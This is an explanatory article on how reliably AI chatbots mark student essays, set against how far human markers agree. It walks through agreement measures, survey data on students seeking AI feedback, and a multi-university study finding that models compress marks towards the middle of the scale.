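# Having an AI grade your own work: criteria, reliability and the ability to judge quality

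## What does a student hand over when an AI marks their work?

Universities mark students' work so that students, employers and other universities can tell how good it is. Students who wanted a verdict before the deadline used to have to ask a person, such as a tutor, friend or parent. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also been able to paste a draft into a chatbot and ask. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to what the user types. An AI grader is an LLM that someone asks for a mark, a verdict or comments on a piece of work, whatever product the LLM is part of. Teachers use AI graders to save time on marking, while students mostly want to know how good their work is before anyone else reads it.

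For example, a second-year psychology student at a UK university might write a 1,500-word essay on how far courts can rely on eyewitnesses. The evening before it is due, the student pastes it into a chatbot and types "What grade would this get?" Within seconds, the chatbot replies "a solid 2:1, around 66" and adds five comments. One praises the structure. The others suggest stating the argument earlier, criticising the studies instead of only describing them, citing more recent research and writing a fuller conclusion.

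Arriving at a mark of "around 66" takes several decisions, and the student has made none of them, even though asking for a mark looks like asking for a single fact.

Marking a piece of work requires choosing criteria, the qualities on which it will be judged. For a psychology essay, these might be knowledge of the research, use of evidence, critical evaluation and structure, though departments differ over which criteria to include and how much weight to give each. The student named no criteria, which left the choice to the AI. Its five comments imply a few, but nothing in the reply shows whether it based the 66 on them.

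Somebody also has to decide what level of each criterion earns a given mark. That level is called a standard. For critical evaluation, an accurate description of the studies might earn a mark in the 50s, while an essay that weighs the weaknesses of one study against another might reach the high 60s. Departments often set out criteria and standards together in a rubric, a table with the criteria down the side and the marks across the top. The student's department very likely has one, but the student did not paste it in.

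UK universities mark most work out of 100 and sort the results into classes: 70 and above is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second (the "2:1" of the reply), 50 to 59 a lower second or 2:2, and 40 to 49 a Third. A 66 is therefore a respectable result, though it sounds poor to a reader used to schools where a good mark starts at 90. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) compared AI marks with human ones on more than 750 student essays by measuring how often the two fell in the same class. This test can accept a larger error and reject a smaller one. The chatbot's 66 for the eyewitness essay would be in the right class if the department would have given it 60, six marks away, but in the wrong class if the department would have given it 70, only four marks away.

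Marking also involves placing the essay against the standard. A lecturer does this with a pile of essays on the same question, and usually with some memory of earlier years' essays, while the chatbot had only this one. The prompt, meaning the text a user sends to an LLM, consisted of a 1,500-word essay and a five-word question, with no rubric, year of study or university name. The company that runs the chatbot typically adds its own instructions, which the student does not see. This was zero-shot marking, because the prompt contained no essays already marked by a human. If the student had added three of last year's essays with their marks, the model could have compared the new essay with them.

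Finally, the student hands over the choice of what to change. A reader could suggest dozens of changes to a 1,500-word essay, and the AI suggested four. The student may spend the rest of the evening looking for recent papers when the department's marker would have been content with the old ones.

The student also can't tell how many marks each of the four suggestions is worth. In holistic marking, the marker gives the whole piece one overall mark. In analytic marking, the marker gives a separate mark for each criterion and combines them. Suppose the department weights its four criteria equally, and a lecturer gives the essay 68 for knowledge, 70 for structure, 64 for use of evidence and 62 for critical evaluation. The average is 66, and the student can see that critical evaluation lowered the mark most. The chatbot's 66 is a holistic mark. The comments beside it look like an analytic breakdown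 but carry no marks, so the student can't tell whether acting on any one of them, or even all four, would raise the essay to 70.

How much this matters depends on what the verdict is for. Summative assessment produces a grade that certifies what a student has achieved, such as the mark the department will record after Friday. Formative assessment gives information the student can still act on. The chatbot's reply was formative because it came on Thursday, in time to act on, but the student had asked a summative question and got a number with some advice. Someone who could make all these decisions well without help would have evaluative judgement, education researchers' term for the ability to decide how good a piece of work is. They call the related skill of understanding and using other people's comments feedback literacy.

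### How many students ask

The fullest figures on students who turn to AI for feedback come from Australia. *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* (Henderson, Bearman and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 6,960 students to an online survey run at four universities (Monash, Deakin, Queensland and the University of Technology Sydney) between August and October 2024. Of these students, 49.7% had sought feedback from generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or other material on request. The study defined feedback broadly. *How students use* (2025), the research team's summary for general readers on Open Forum, gives examples ranging from typing questions into ChatGPT to getting suggested edits, extra ideas or an account of a draft's strengths and weaknesses. The 49.7% would therefore include any students who asked for a grade, along with many who did not.

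The half who had sought AI feedback also came from a group of 6,960 students who had all already said they used generative AI for their studies, as *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*, by Student Voice AI, points out. The wider survey, reported by Chung et al., had more than 8,000 respondents, so the share of all respondents who had sought AI feedback is nearer to four in ten. According to FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*, only about 5% of the invited students replied, and those with strong views on AI may well have been the most likely to do so.

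Henderson and colleagues had 3,328 students compare AI feedback with their teachers' feedback. 84% rated AI feedback somewhat or very helpful, and 82% said the same of teachers' feedback. Teachers got the top rating, "very helpful", more often, and Henderson and colleagues conclude that students found teachers more helpful overall. Students also trusted teachers much more, with 90.5% rating their teachers' feedback somewhat or very trustworthy, against 60.1% for AI. At least 24% of these students must therefore have found AI feedback helpful but not trustworthy.

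In their written comments, students valued AI feedback because it was quick, easy to get, easy to understand and plentiful, and because asking for it felt less risky than going to a teacher. One liked being able to ask "stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher." Feedback can have all these merits and still be wrong, and students doubted AI's reliability, its knowledge of their discipline and its grasp of what the assignment wanted. Buckingham Shum, who worked on the study, and Girdler add that students found teachers better at picking out the specific things that needed fixing. Another student was sceptical because AI "appears to confirm some thoughts I have", which is a fair worry about any verdict on one's own essay.

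Students who had not used AI for feedback gave several reasons. About 29% doubted its quality or did not trust it, 23% had values that put them off the technology, 9% were concerned about cheating, and 6% already got feedback elsewhere. Surprisingly, 28% did not know they could use AI this way, although all of them used it for some other part of their studies. That share has probably shrunk since. Universities have also begun to offer chatbots that draw on a course's own materials, which might change how far students trust the feedback. Buckingham Shum and Girdler note that very few students had tried these by late 2024.

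More recent surveys show far more AI use but are less helpful on feedback. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, run for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common uses were having concepts explained (61%) and having articles summarised (49%). Stephenson and Armstrong did not ask about feedback or grades, so the 94% doesn't show how many students had a chatbot assess a draft. The figure may also be too high. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026) drew more than 7,000 responses from students at UK universities and found that 30% did not use generative AI at all, for study or anything else. The gap is too large to be chance, and differences in who answered, and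 when, seem the most likely explanation.

In a 2025 YouGov poll of more than 1,000 home undergraduates at UK universities, 66% used AI for their degree. Of those, 52% had used it to suggest improvements to graded work they had already created, which is about a third of all the students polled. Among the AI users, 78% considered getting such suggestions acceptable.

Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports on a survey of 3,801 US students in October 2025. Sixty per cent said they used AI at least weekly to check answers on homework or classroom assignments. This is probably 60% of those who use AI, since only 57% of all the students used it weekly for coursework. Checking an answer is also easier than giving a grade, because the mark for an essay on eyewitnesses, unlike the answer to a statistics exercise, depends on who is marking and against what criteria.

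None of these researchers asked students whether they have a chatbot predict their marks, but companies evidently think there is demand. Grammarly, which makes writing software, sells students an AI grader under the slogan "predict your grade", with one free estimate a day and unlimited estimates for subscribers. In *Predict your grade with AI Grader*, Grammarly explains that the tool bases its estimate on the assignment details and rubric the student provides, and warns that nobody should take the estimate as the actual grade.

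### Why they ask a chatbot

Some students use AI to work out what an assignment requires, partly because departments leave them guessing. *Trained to stop learning*, a 2026 report by the UK higher education news and analysis site Wonkhe, surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions and ran focus groups. A majority of students who thought their marking criteria were unclear found AI useful for making sense of an assignment, while those who thought the criteria were clear were less likely to. One biomedical student described getting a brief, a rubric and a template for the same assignment, each with different requirements.

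Wonkhe concludes that unclear expectations appear to drive students to AI directly. The survey data are not enough to establish this, because they show only an association between answers that students gave at one time. Struggling with a module may lead a student both to find the criteria obscure and to lean on AI, perhaps however well the department wrote its rubric. The evidence for a link with late feedback is even weaker. Students in the focus groups complained that comments on one assignment arrived after they had started the next, and one said there was "no chance to develop on the feedback." Wonkhe's researchers reason that when feedback comes too late to use, students care only about the grade and use AI to produce work instead of to learn. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it.

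A computing student in the focus groups handed over less than the psychology student did. He gave ChatGPT his finished report and the marking rubric, and asked it to grade the work and find the gaps. The department's rubric supplied the criteria and standards, so the model only had to judge the report against them and suggest changes. He said his marks improved afterwards, but one person's recollection is weak evidence. Students in the same groups also said they used AI more to test themselves when they knew they would have to explain their work in person.

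In *How can ChatGPT be used for assessment and feedback?*, OpenAI advises against relying on its models for assessment decisions without a "human in the loop", and says that doing so breaches its usage policies. The human in the loop is a person who may use the AI's help but makes the final decision on their own judgement. OpenAI advises this because its models have biases, make mistakes and cannot capture the full complexity of a student or an educational setting. It does think that ChatGPT can help students think through and improve their drafts.

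The advice seems to be meant for teachers. A lecturer can overrule a 66 proposed by ChatGPT because the lecturer knows what a 66 looks like in that department. The psychology student breaks no rule by asking for a mark, since the department will still decide the one that counts. Until it does, though, the only person involved is the student, who asked because they did not know what the essay was worth. *Feedback and GenAI* (2025), a briefing from CRADLE, an assessment research centre at Deakin University, reports that students typically seek AI feedback on their own and frequently tell no one. A tutor who might think 66 too high then has no chance to say so.

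## How is a marker's reliability measured, and how reliable are human markers?

People use "reliable" to mean three different things. If the psychology student pastes the eyewitness essay into a new chat, asks the same question and gets 66 again, that is evidence of reliability in only one of these senses.

A marker that gives the same essay the same mark again shows test-retest reliability, which is called intra-rater reliability when the marker is a person. Agreement, or inter-rater reliability, is how closely different markers' marks match. Testing it here would mean comparing the essay's mark of 66 with the marks lecturers in the student's department would give. Validity is whether a mark reflects the qualities it is supposed to measure. This essay's mark ought to depend on things like knowledge of the research and critical evaluation, not on how many long words the student used.

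A lecturer who gave every essay 62 would have perfect test-retest reliability, but the marks would be useless. AI graders can have a milder form of this problem. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the study behind the University of Cambridge's comparison of AI and human marks, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 165 psychology assignments from three UK universities five times each. Each model got the same prompt every time, with no marked examples, and ran on the setting that allows the least randomness. The repeat marks were nearly identical, with intraclass correlations between 0.968 and 0.999, where 1 means an exact match. Yet the models agreed only moderately with the marks the universities had awarded. Chatbots normally run with more randomness, so a student may well see more variation.

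Human markers often give the same essay a different mark when they mark it again. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes an experiment at California State University in which readers marked the same two essays twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale, without knowing they were re-marking them. The two marks were identical in 20% of cases and within one point of each other in 58%.

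Two markers can also agree for bad reasons. Developers of the essay-scoring programs that predate today's chatbots judged them mainly by how well their marks matched human ones. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) tested such programs by altering as much as a quarter of a response. The programs still gave it a high score, although a careful reader would have noticed the damage.

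### Measures of agreement

Agreement is the easiest of the three to measure, because it requires only two lists of marks. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same marker.

Suppose a human marker scores ten essays on a four-point scale as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. An AI grader scores the same essays, in the same order, as 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

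| Measure | What it is | Result for the ten essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of essays with identical marks | 50% |
| Adjacent agreement | Share of essays with marks no more than a set distance apart, here one point | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the gap between the two marks, in either direction | 0.5 points |
| Signed bias | Average of the AI's mark minus the human's | −0.1 points |
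| Rank correlation | How similarly the two markers order the essays, with 1 for the same order | 0.88 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | Agreement beyond chance, with heavier penalties for larger gaps | 0.66 |

Adjacent agreement depends on how far apart two marks can be and still count as agreeing. Corsi and colleagues allowed a difference of three points on a scale of 0 to 100, which is fairly strict. One point on a four-point scale is a quarter of the scale, and Meadows and Billington warn that adjacent agreement on such short scales makes markers look more consistent than they are. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) allowed a one-point difference anyway, partly because its human assessors were often inconsistent by about that much.

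Signed bias shows whether a marker is generous or harsh overall. It can be close to zero even when individual marks are wrong, as in the example, where two marks that were too high almost cancel three that were too low. Rank correlation does not detect overall generosity or harshness. A lecturer who always marked eight points below their colleagues would put the essays in the same order and score a perfect 1, even though the student's 66 would become a 58.

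QWK is an attempt to get all of this into one number, and it is the measure researchers most often use for AI graders. When Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies, 40 of them reported it. The formula is:

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weight is the square of the difference between the two marks, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. In the example, the marks differ by one point on five essays and match on the other five, so the observed disagreement is 5.

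The chance figure is the disagreement that would result if each marker gave the same number of each mark as before but assigned them to essays at random. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) gives the usual method, which is to multiply, for each possible pair of marks, the number of essays that got the first mark from the human by the number that got the second from the AI, then divide by the total number of essays. Here the human gave two essays a 1 and the AI gave six essays a 3, so chance would produce that pair 2 × 6 ÷ 10 = 1.2 times. The marks are two points apart, so each occurrence counts 4, and the pair adds 4.8 to the total. The total for all pairs is 14.6, so QWK is 1 − 5/14.6, or about 0.66.

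The AI's agreement in this example is "good" on the scale that Li and colleagues use, where "good" covers 0.61 to 0.80, and "substantial" on a similar scale in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026). Yet the AI gave the ten students only the middle two marks of a four-point scale. The two weakest writers earned a 1 but got a 2, the same mark as the two who earned a 2, so they can't see that they are at the bottom. The three best got a 3 and look average.

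QWK also depends heavily on which essays are being marked. Suppose the human gives ten more ordinary essays five 2s and then five 3s, and the AI gives them 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Again half the marks match exactly, every mark is within one point, and the observed disagreement is 5. This time the disagreement expected by chance is also 5, so QWK is 0. The AI's marks are as close to the human's, on average, as before, but the essays are now all of middling quality, so an error of one point is as large as the real differences between them. This is a serious problem for university work, where marks tend to bunch together. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* reports adjacent agreement alongside QWK for a similar reason.

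Tests that count require more than "good" reliability. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual thresholds for automated scoring in live use as 0.70 for acceptable and 0.80 for strong. The AI in the example would not meet the acceptable threshold.

### How far human markers agree

Human markers' own inconsistency limits how closely an AI grader can match them, and they are often inconsistent when marking essays. In 1912, Starch and Elliott gave 142 English teachers copies of the same test paper, and the marks ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. Each teacher saw only that paper and had no others to compare it with, just as the chatbot was given only the student's essay.

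Two studies of UK universities come closer to the student's situation. Both report correlations, which are 1 when two markers' marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Laming (1990) studied an exam marked by pairs of markers who did not see each other's marks. In one year, the pairs' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.72. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers across the compulsory units of a psychology degree. The correlations varied more for optional units, which had fewer students, and some were not statistically significant.

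If marks follow a bell curve, two markers whose marks correlate at 0.47 will put a random pair of essays in the same order only about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance. At a correlation of 0.93, they will do so nearly nine times in ten.

Even these figures may overstate how reliable human markers are. In a second year of the same exam, Laming found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.37, which he considered too low to justify the degree classes students received. Corsi and colleagues quote only the better year in the human benchmark for their AI results. Dracup's figures come from second marking, and *Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* explains that the second marker can see the first marker's grade unless the marking is blind. A marker who knows that a colleague gave 66 is probably less likely to give 55.

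Dracup was nonetheless fairly reassured. When he averaged each student's marks across all units, the first and second markers' averages correlated at 0.93, and he estimated that the great majority of students ended up within two percentage points of the result they deserved. Harsh and generous marking cancel out over a whole degree, which makes the final degree class more reliable but doesn't help a student who wants to know how good one essay is.

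Marking is least reliable for essays. Studies from the 1970s found that markers' scores on physics and electronic engineering exams usually correlated at 0.9 or above, and re-marking of some O-level and A-level maths papers produced correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. For the written papers of one English A-level, the correlations were between 0.73 and 0.85.

Part of the reason is that essay markers do not all look for the same things. In *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016) interviewed 24 experienced assessors from four subjects at UK universities. They used a version of the repertory grid, a technique in which people compare several examples and explain what makes them alike or different. This brings out the criteria assessors actually use, which may not be the ones in the department's handbook. The assessors differed over which criteria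 they used, how they ranked them and how they scored work against them. So two careful lecturers can give the eyewitness essay 62 and 68 if one cares most about critical evaluation and the other about range of reading.

Human markers can agree much more closely than this. Xiong and colleagues describe a writing assessment in a southeastern US state in which two trained raters scored each of nearly 15,000 stories by pupils in Grades 6 to 8, roughly ages 11 to 14. The raters gave the same score about 91% of the time, and QWK was 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95 for the three grades. QWK can't be higher than the ordinary correlation between the same two sets of marks, because it also falls when one marker is harsher than the other. The gap between these raters and the university markers is therefore, if anything, wider than it appears from the figures.

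Several features of the school test make agreement easier. All the pupils in a grade read the same passage and did the same writing task based on it, and trained raters chose between five scores, each with its own description. University essays may take quite different approaches, and the three universities in the study by Corsi and colleagues allowed either 17 or 32 different marks. A university could copy the school test, but Meadows and Billington point out that a stricter mark scheme tends to raise reliability and lower validity, for example because a good answer that nobody foresaw can no longer earn high marks.

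### Why one human mark is not the truth about an essay

If another lecturer would have given an essay a different mark, some of the difference between the AI's mark and the first lecturer's is due to the lecturer. Studies of AI graders usually treat the human mark as correct and count the whole difference as the AI's error.

Classical test theory, which psychologists have used since the early 1900s, treats every mark as a true score plus an error. For an essay, the true score is the average mark it would get from a very large number of qualified markers. The error is how far a particular marker's mark is above or below that average.

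An AI grader that always gave the true score would still disagree with the lecturer whenever the lecturer's mark contained some error, and the theory predicts by how much. If the marks of two equally good human markers correlate at r, then r is the share of the variation in their marks that comes from true scores. A correlation is the square root of the share of variation that one thing explains in another, so the perfect grader would correlate with a single human marker at √r. Using the figures from Laming's better year, that gives a maximum of between 0.69 and 0.85, which no machine could reliably beat.

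The prediction holds up well in second-language speaking assessment, where researchers have collected enough marks to test it. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency scores from 80 raters. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, so the predicted correlation between a single rater and the true score is the square root of 0.39, or 0.62. The observed correlation between a single rater and the average of all 80 was also 0.62, and that average is close to a true score because individual errors largely cancel.

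A machine can therefore agree with a human marker more closely than two human markers agree with each other. A perfect grader would reach 0.69 with markers who reach only 0.47 with each other, because only one of the two sets of marks being compared would contain errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows the same for QWK by simulation. It generates true scores for 1,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 10, then adds random error to produce "human" marks. The true scores, used as the marks of an ideal grader, agreed with the noisy marks better than two sets of noisy marks agreed with each other, and this advantage tended to grow as the noise increased.

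This makes a single agreement figure hard to interpret. Suppose an AI grader's marks correlate with a lecturer's at 0.65. If the marks of lecturers in that department correlate with each other at 0.47, then 0.65 is close to the highest correlation any grader could reach. If they correlate at 0.93, the maximum is 0.96 and the AI is doing badly. Corsi and colleagues had only one final mark for each assignment, so they took their human benchmark from other studies, and readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the AI graders.

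The same theory gives the typical error in a human mark, which is the standard deviation of the marks (how widely they spread) multiplied by √(1 − r). With a standard deviation of 10, which is within the range at the three universities, and r = 0.72, the highest of Laming's correlations, the typical error is about 5 marks. If a lecturer gave the eyewitness essay 66, its true score would lie between about 61 and 71 roughly two times in three. With a correlation of 0.47, the range would be 59 to 73, from a lower second to a First. So even if a chatbot predicted the lecturer's 66 exactly, the essay's true score would still be uncertain.

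One way round the problem is to compare the AI's marks with estimates of the true scores. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) does this with a measure called proportional reduction in mean squared error. It takes the average squared gap between the AI's marks and the estimated true scores, divides it by the variance of the true scores and subtracts the result from 1. A grader that always gave the true score would get 1, and one that gave every essay the average mark would get 0. To estimate the true scores, though, researchers need more than one human mark for at least some of the essays, and many collections of marked work don't have that.

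Another way to measure reliability is generalizability theory, which splits error by source, whereas classical test theory puts all of it into one term. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two human raters and seven AI models score 120 pieces of writing in Chinese by 30 US college students, each of whom did four tasks. This design let them separate how much scores varied because of the student, the rater and the task, and estimate how much more reliable the scores would become with extra raters or tasks.

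Neither method can correct an error that all the markers share, because the true score is only an average of markers' opinions. If everyone in the department gives too much credit for confident prose, the average of a hundred of their marks will be very stable but still too high for confidently written work.

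## How closely do AI marks match human marks?

Corsi and colleagues compared AI graders with lecturers on 761 undergraduate psychology assignments from a UK university. The eyewitness essay is the same kind of work, so their October 2026 study is the best guide to how far the student's 66 can be trusted.

Students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham volunteered work that their departments had already marked for their degrees. The researchers started with 934 pieces, then left out 172 short-form ones and one that a model failed to mark. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays. Manchester Met supplied 456 pieces and Nottingham 172. A little over half of those were coursework essays, and most of the rest were research reports, case studies and responses to set scenarios. The average length ranged from 1,325 words at Cambridge to 1,730 at Manchester Met, so a typical piece was about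 as long as the eyewitness essay.

In March 2026 the researchers gave each assignment to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used Flash, one of Google's smaller models, because Google's larger ones could not keep up with the volume. Each model saw one assignment at a time, with no marked examples, and had to choose from the marks the university allows. In the 60s, all three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68.

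The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments (153) and kept, for each model, the prompt whose marks came closest to the lecturers'. The results below come from using those prompts on the other 608. All 27 prompts cast the model as an experienced examiner at that university, and the three winning prompts also told it what share of students there usually get a First, a 2:1 and so on. The psychology student's five-word question did neither. For every model, the barest prompt produced larger errors on the 153 practice assignments than the winning prompt did. Some of that gap is luck, since the researchers picked the winners on those same assignments, but the results below probably make AI graders look a little more accurate than they would be in an ordinary chat.

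| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| Best QWK | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| Same degree class as the lecturer | 55–63% | 34–37% | 48–57% |
| Within three marks of the lecturer | 38–51% | 25–29% | 37–46% |
| Average gap from the lecturer's mark | 5.0–6.3 marks | 8.3–8.6 marks | 5.1–5.9 marks |

The ranges cover the three models and four ways of combining their marks. The best QWK at each university came from an average of the three models' marks, but the best single model scored nearly as high (0.609, 0.334 and 0.409). On the scale that Li and colleagues use, 0.616 is only just "good", and 0.345 is "fair".

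Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Met, where Claude did best. Claude's marks at Manchester Met had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the lecturers' marks. By the calculation used for human markers, a model with that correlation would put two random pieces of work in the lecturer's order about 65 times in 100. GPT-5.4 at Cambridge, with a rank correlation of 0.67, would do so about 74 times in 100. The Cambridge figure is within the range that human markers achieve with one another, while the figures for Manchester Met and Nottingham are at the bottom of that range or below it.

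A useful baseline for these results is a marker who reads nothing and gives every essay its university's average mark. The fair measure for comparison is root mean squared error, an average error that counts big misses more heavily, because for this marker it equals the standard deviation of the lecturers' marks, which is 9.0 at Cambridge, 11.2 at Manchester Met and 7.0 at Nottingham. The three models had errors of 7.3 to 8.2 at Cambridge, so reading the essays clearly helped. At Manchester Met their errors were 10.6 to 10.9, barely better than not reading. At Nottingham, Gemini's error was 6.7, but GPT-5.4 and Claude both had errors of 7.6, worse than the marker who reads nothing, mainly because they consistently marked three or four points too low.

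The results for degree classes are similar. Giving every piece a 2:1 would have been right for 53% of the Cambridge essays and 36% of the Manchester Met work, while the models were right for 55–62% and 34–37%. The models can to some extent tell better work from worse, since their QWK is well above the 0 they would get by giving every piece the same mark. But when a chatbot tells a student that an essay is a 2:1, much of its chance of being right comes from how common 2:1s are.

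The models' average error was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and the wider spread of marks at Manchester Met explains little of this gap. Manchester Met has more very good and very bad work, which the models mark least accurately, but Corsi and colleagues calculated that the gap would shrink by only about 0.4 marks if the two universities had the same mix of degree classes. Even among work that lecturers had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. Manchester Met's assignments may be harder for a model to mark, or its lecturers' marks may be less consistent, but the study can't separate these explanations.

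The kind of assignment affects whether a mark comes out too low. At Manchester Met, the three models' combined mark was 6.0 marks too low on average for research and lab reports and 1.4 too low for coursework essays. The typical size of the error, ignoring direction, was about the same for both. So a student whose lab report gets 58 from an AI has more reason to think the mark is harsh than one whose essay gets 58.

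### Why weak and strong essays both come back near 60

All three models pulled their marks towards the middle. This is scale compression, and it accounts for most of the pattern in their errors.

The models' marks had roughly the same average, between 59.8 and 62.0, but varied less than the lecturers' marks. Their standard deviation was 0.46 to 0.83 times the lecturers', depending on the model and the university. Because the models' marks varied less and the models also ranked the work imperfectly, their marks for two assignments that lecturers had marked 10 points apart differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average.

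Whether a model is too generous or too harsh therefore depends on how good the lecturer thought the work was:

| Lecturer's mark | AI mark compared with the lecturer's, on average |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 and above | 11.9 too low |

Suppose the psychology student's department would give the eyewitness essay 48. Adding the models' average error for that band, 11.6 marks, gives about 60. If the department would give the essay 74, subtracting the average error for that band, 11.9 marks, gives about 62, so a Third and a First end up two marks apart. These averages are a little crude here, because the group below 50 includes failing work that the models over-marked by far more than they would a 48. A straight line fitted through all the results gives about 57 and 64 instead. Either way, a gap of 26 marks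 shrinks to seven or fewer. The weaker student is told the essay is fine, and the stronger one may spend time repairing an essay that was already a First.

The models don't cause all of this. Lecturers' marks contain error, and an unusually low mark is more likely than not to be too low, so a second lecturer would tend to give the same essay a bit more. Even a perfect grader, which always gave the true score, would therefore seem to over-mark work with very low marks and under-mark work with very high ones. In classical test theory, if two lecturers' marks correlate at r, a 10-point gap in one lecturer's marks corresponds to a gap of 10 × r in true scores. With the correlations from Laming's better year, 0.47 to 0.72, a perfect grader would shrink a 10-point gap to between 4.7 and 7.2 points.

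The models shrank it to between 2.5 and 3. So if marking at the three universities is about as reliable as in Laming's better year, human error accounts for a good part of the apparent compression and the models for the rest. The exact split is unknown because each assignment has only one final mark. The spread of the marks also suggests that both contribute. A perfect grader's marks would be 0.69 to 0.85 times as spread out as the lecturers'. Claude's marks at Nottingham were within that range, at 0.83, but Gemini's at Cambridge were far below it, at 0.46.

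The table above starts from the lecturer's mark, but the student has only the chatbot's 66 and wants to predict the lecturer's. For these models a 66 was a high mark, about five points above their average. A rough calculation from the pooled results, using the three models' combined mark, suggests that a lecturer would give work the models marked at 66 about 67 or 68 on average. About two times in three, though, the lecturer's mark would be between 59 and 76, which runs from a 2:2 to a comfortable First.

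Corsi and colleagues tested two corrections that a student might try on compressed marks. Adding 3.9 to every mark from Claude, the harshest model, worked fairly well, cutting its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. They then also stretched each model's marks away from the middle until they were as spread out as the lecturers' marks. For Claude this raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.49, because some essays now got the very high and very low marks that lecturers had given, but the average error went back up to 7.6. Stretching would give a student more extreme predictions that were more often badly wrong, because it also pushes mistaken marks further from the middle. If the model has mistakenly put a mediocre essay five points above its average, doubling the spread puts it ten points above.

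Researchers had already seen compression in smaller studies of single models. Lundgren (2024) found that AI marks clustered in the middle of the scale, and Wetzler and colleagues (2025) found that AI graders were more lenient than instructors on weak psychology essays and harsher on strong ones. Corsi and colleagues found that models from three competing companies all compressed marks at three universities, even though each model had been told how marks there were usually distributed.

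### Does it help to ask a second chatbot?

A student who doubts an AI's mark of 66 can paste the essay into another company's chatbot. If that chatbot gives it 65, the first mark seems confirmed. Universities also use second markers to check the first, which works when the two markers make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes then cancel out.

The three models usually erred in the same direction. All three marked below the lecturer on 43% of assignments and above the lecturer on 20%, a total of 63%. If their errors had been unrelated, the total would have been about 19%. Some of the overlap comes from compression, which makes any model mark weak work too high and strong work too low. Corsi and colleagues therefore compared the errors after allowing for the lecturer's mark, and the correlations between the models' errors were still 0.74 to 0.78. Among assignments to which lecturers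 had given the same mark, those that GPT-5.4 marked unusually high tended to get high marks from Claude and Gemini too.

Some of the overlap between the models' errors may come from the lecturers' own mistakes. If a lecturer marked an essay five points too low, three good graders would all seem to have marked it five points too high, and their "errors" would match because all three were correct. The correlations alone can't rule this out. But the models all give credit for complicated sentences, and the lecturers don't, so at least some of the overlap is real bias.

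Averaging the three models' marks was not significantly better than using the best single model at any of the universities. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the lecturers. The reliability of their combined mark was 0.92 there, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 at Nottingham and 0.87 at Cambridge. A student who gets the same mark from a second chatbot has therefore learned very little about how the department would mark the work. Averaging is still modestly useful because the best model differed between universities, and using the average avoids having to guess which model to trust.

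Asking the chatbot how sure it is doesn't help identify its accurate marks either. Each model rated its confidence in every mark from 0 to 100. Claude gave 62 more than half the time. Gemini's ratings averaged 88 and GPT-5.4's 77, and neither varied much. Claude's ratings had no relation to how far off its marks were. For Gemini and GPT-5.4, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

Asking the same chatbot again can produce a different degree class. The models' repeat marks were nearly identical at the least random setting, which ordinary chat windows don't offer. Even at that setting, GPT-5.4's five marks for the same assignment fell in more than one degree class about 13% of the time.

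In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT on the web because students were most likely to use it. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant each mark 15 first-year bioscience essays five times, starting a new chat every time. The models marked seven criteria separately against the department's rubric, and the researchers combined these into an overall mark. The repeat marks were fairly stable. The overall marks for the typical essay had a standard deviation of 1.5 points with GPT-4o and 2.0 with GPT-5.1, and the intraclass correlations were 0.97 and 0.82, respectively.

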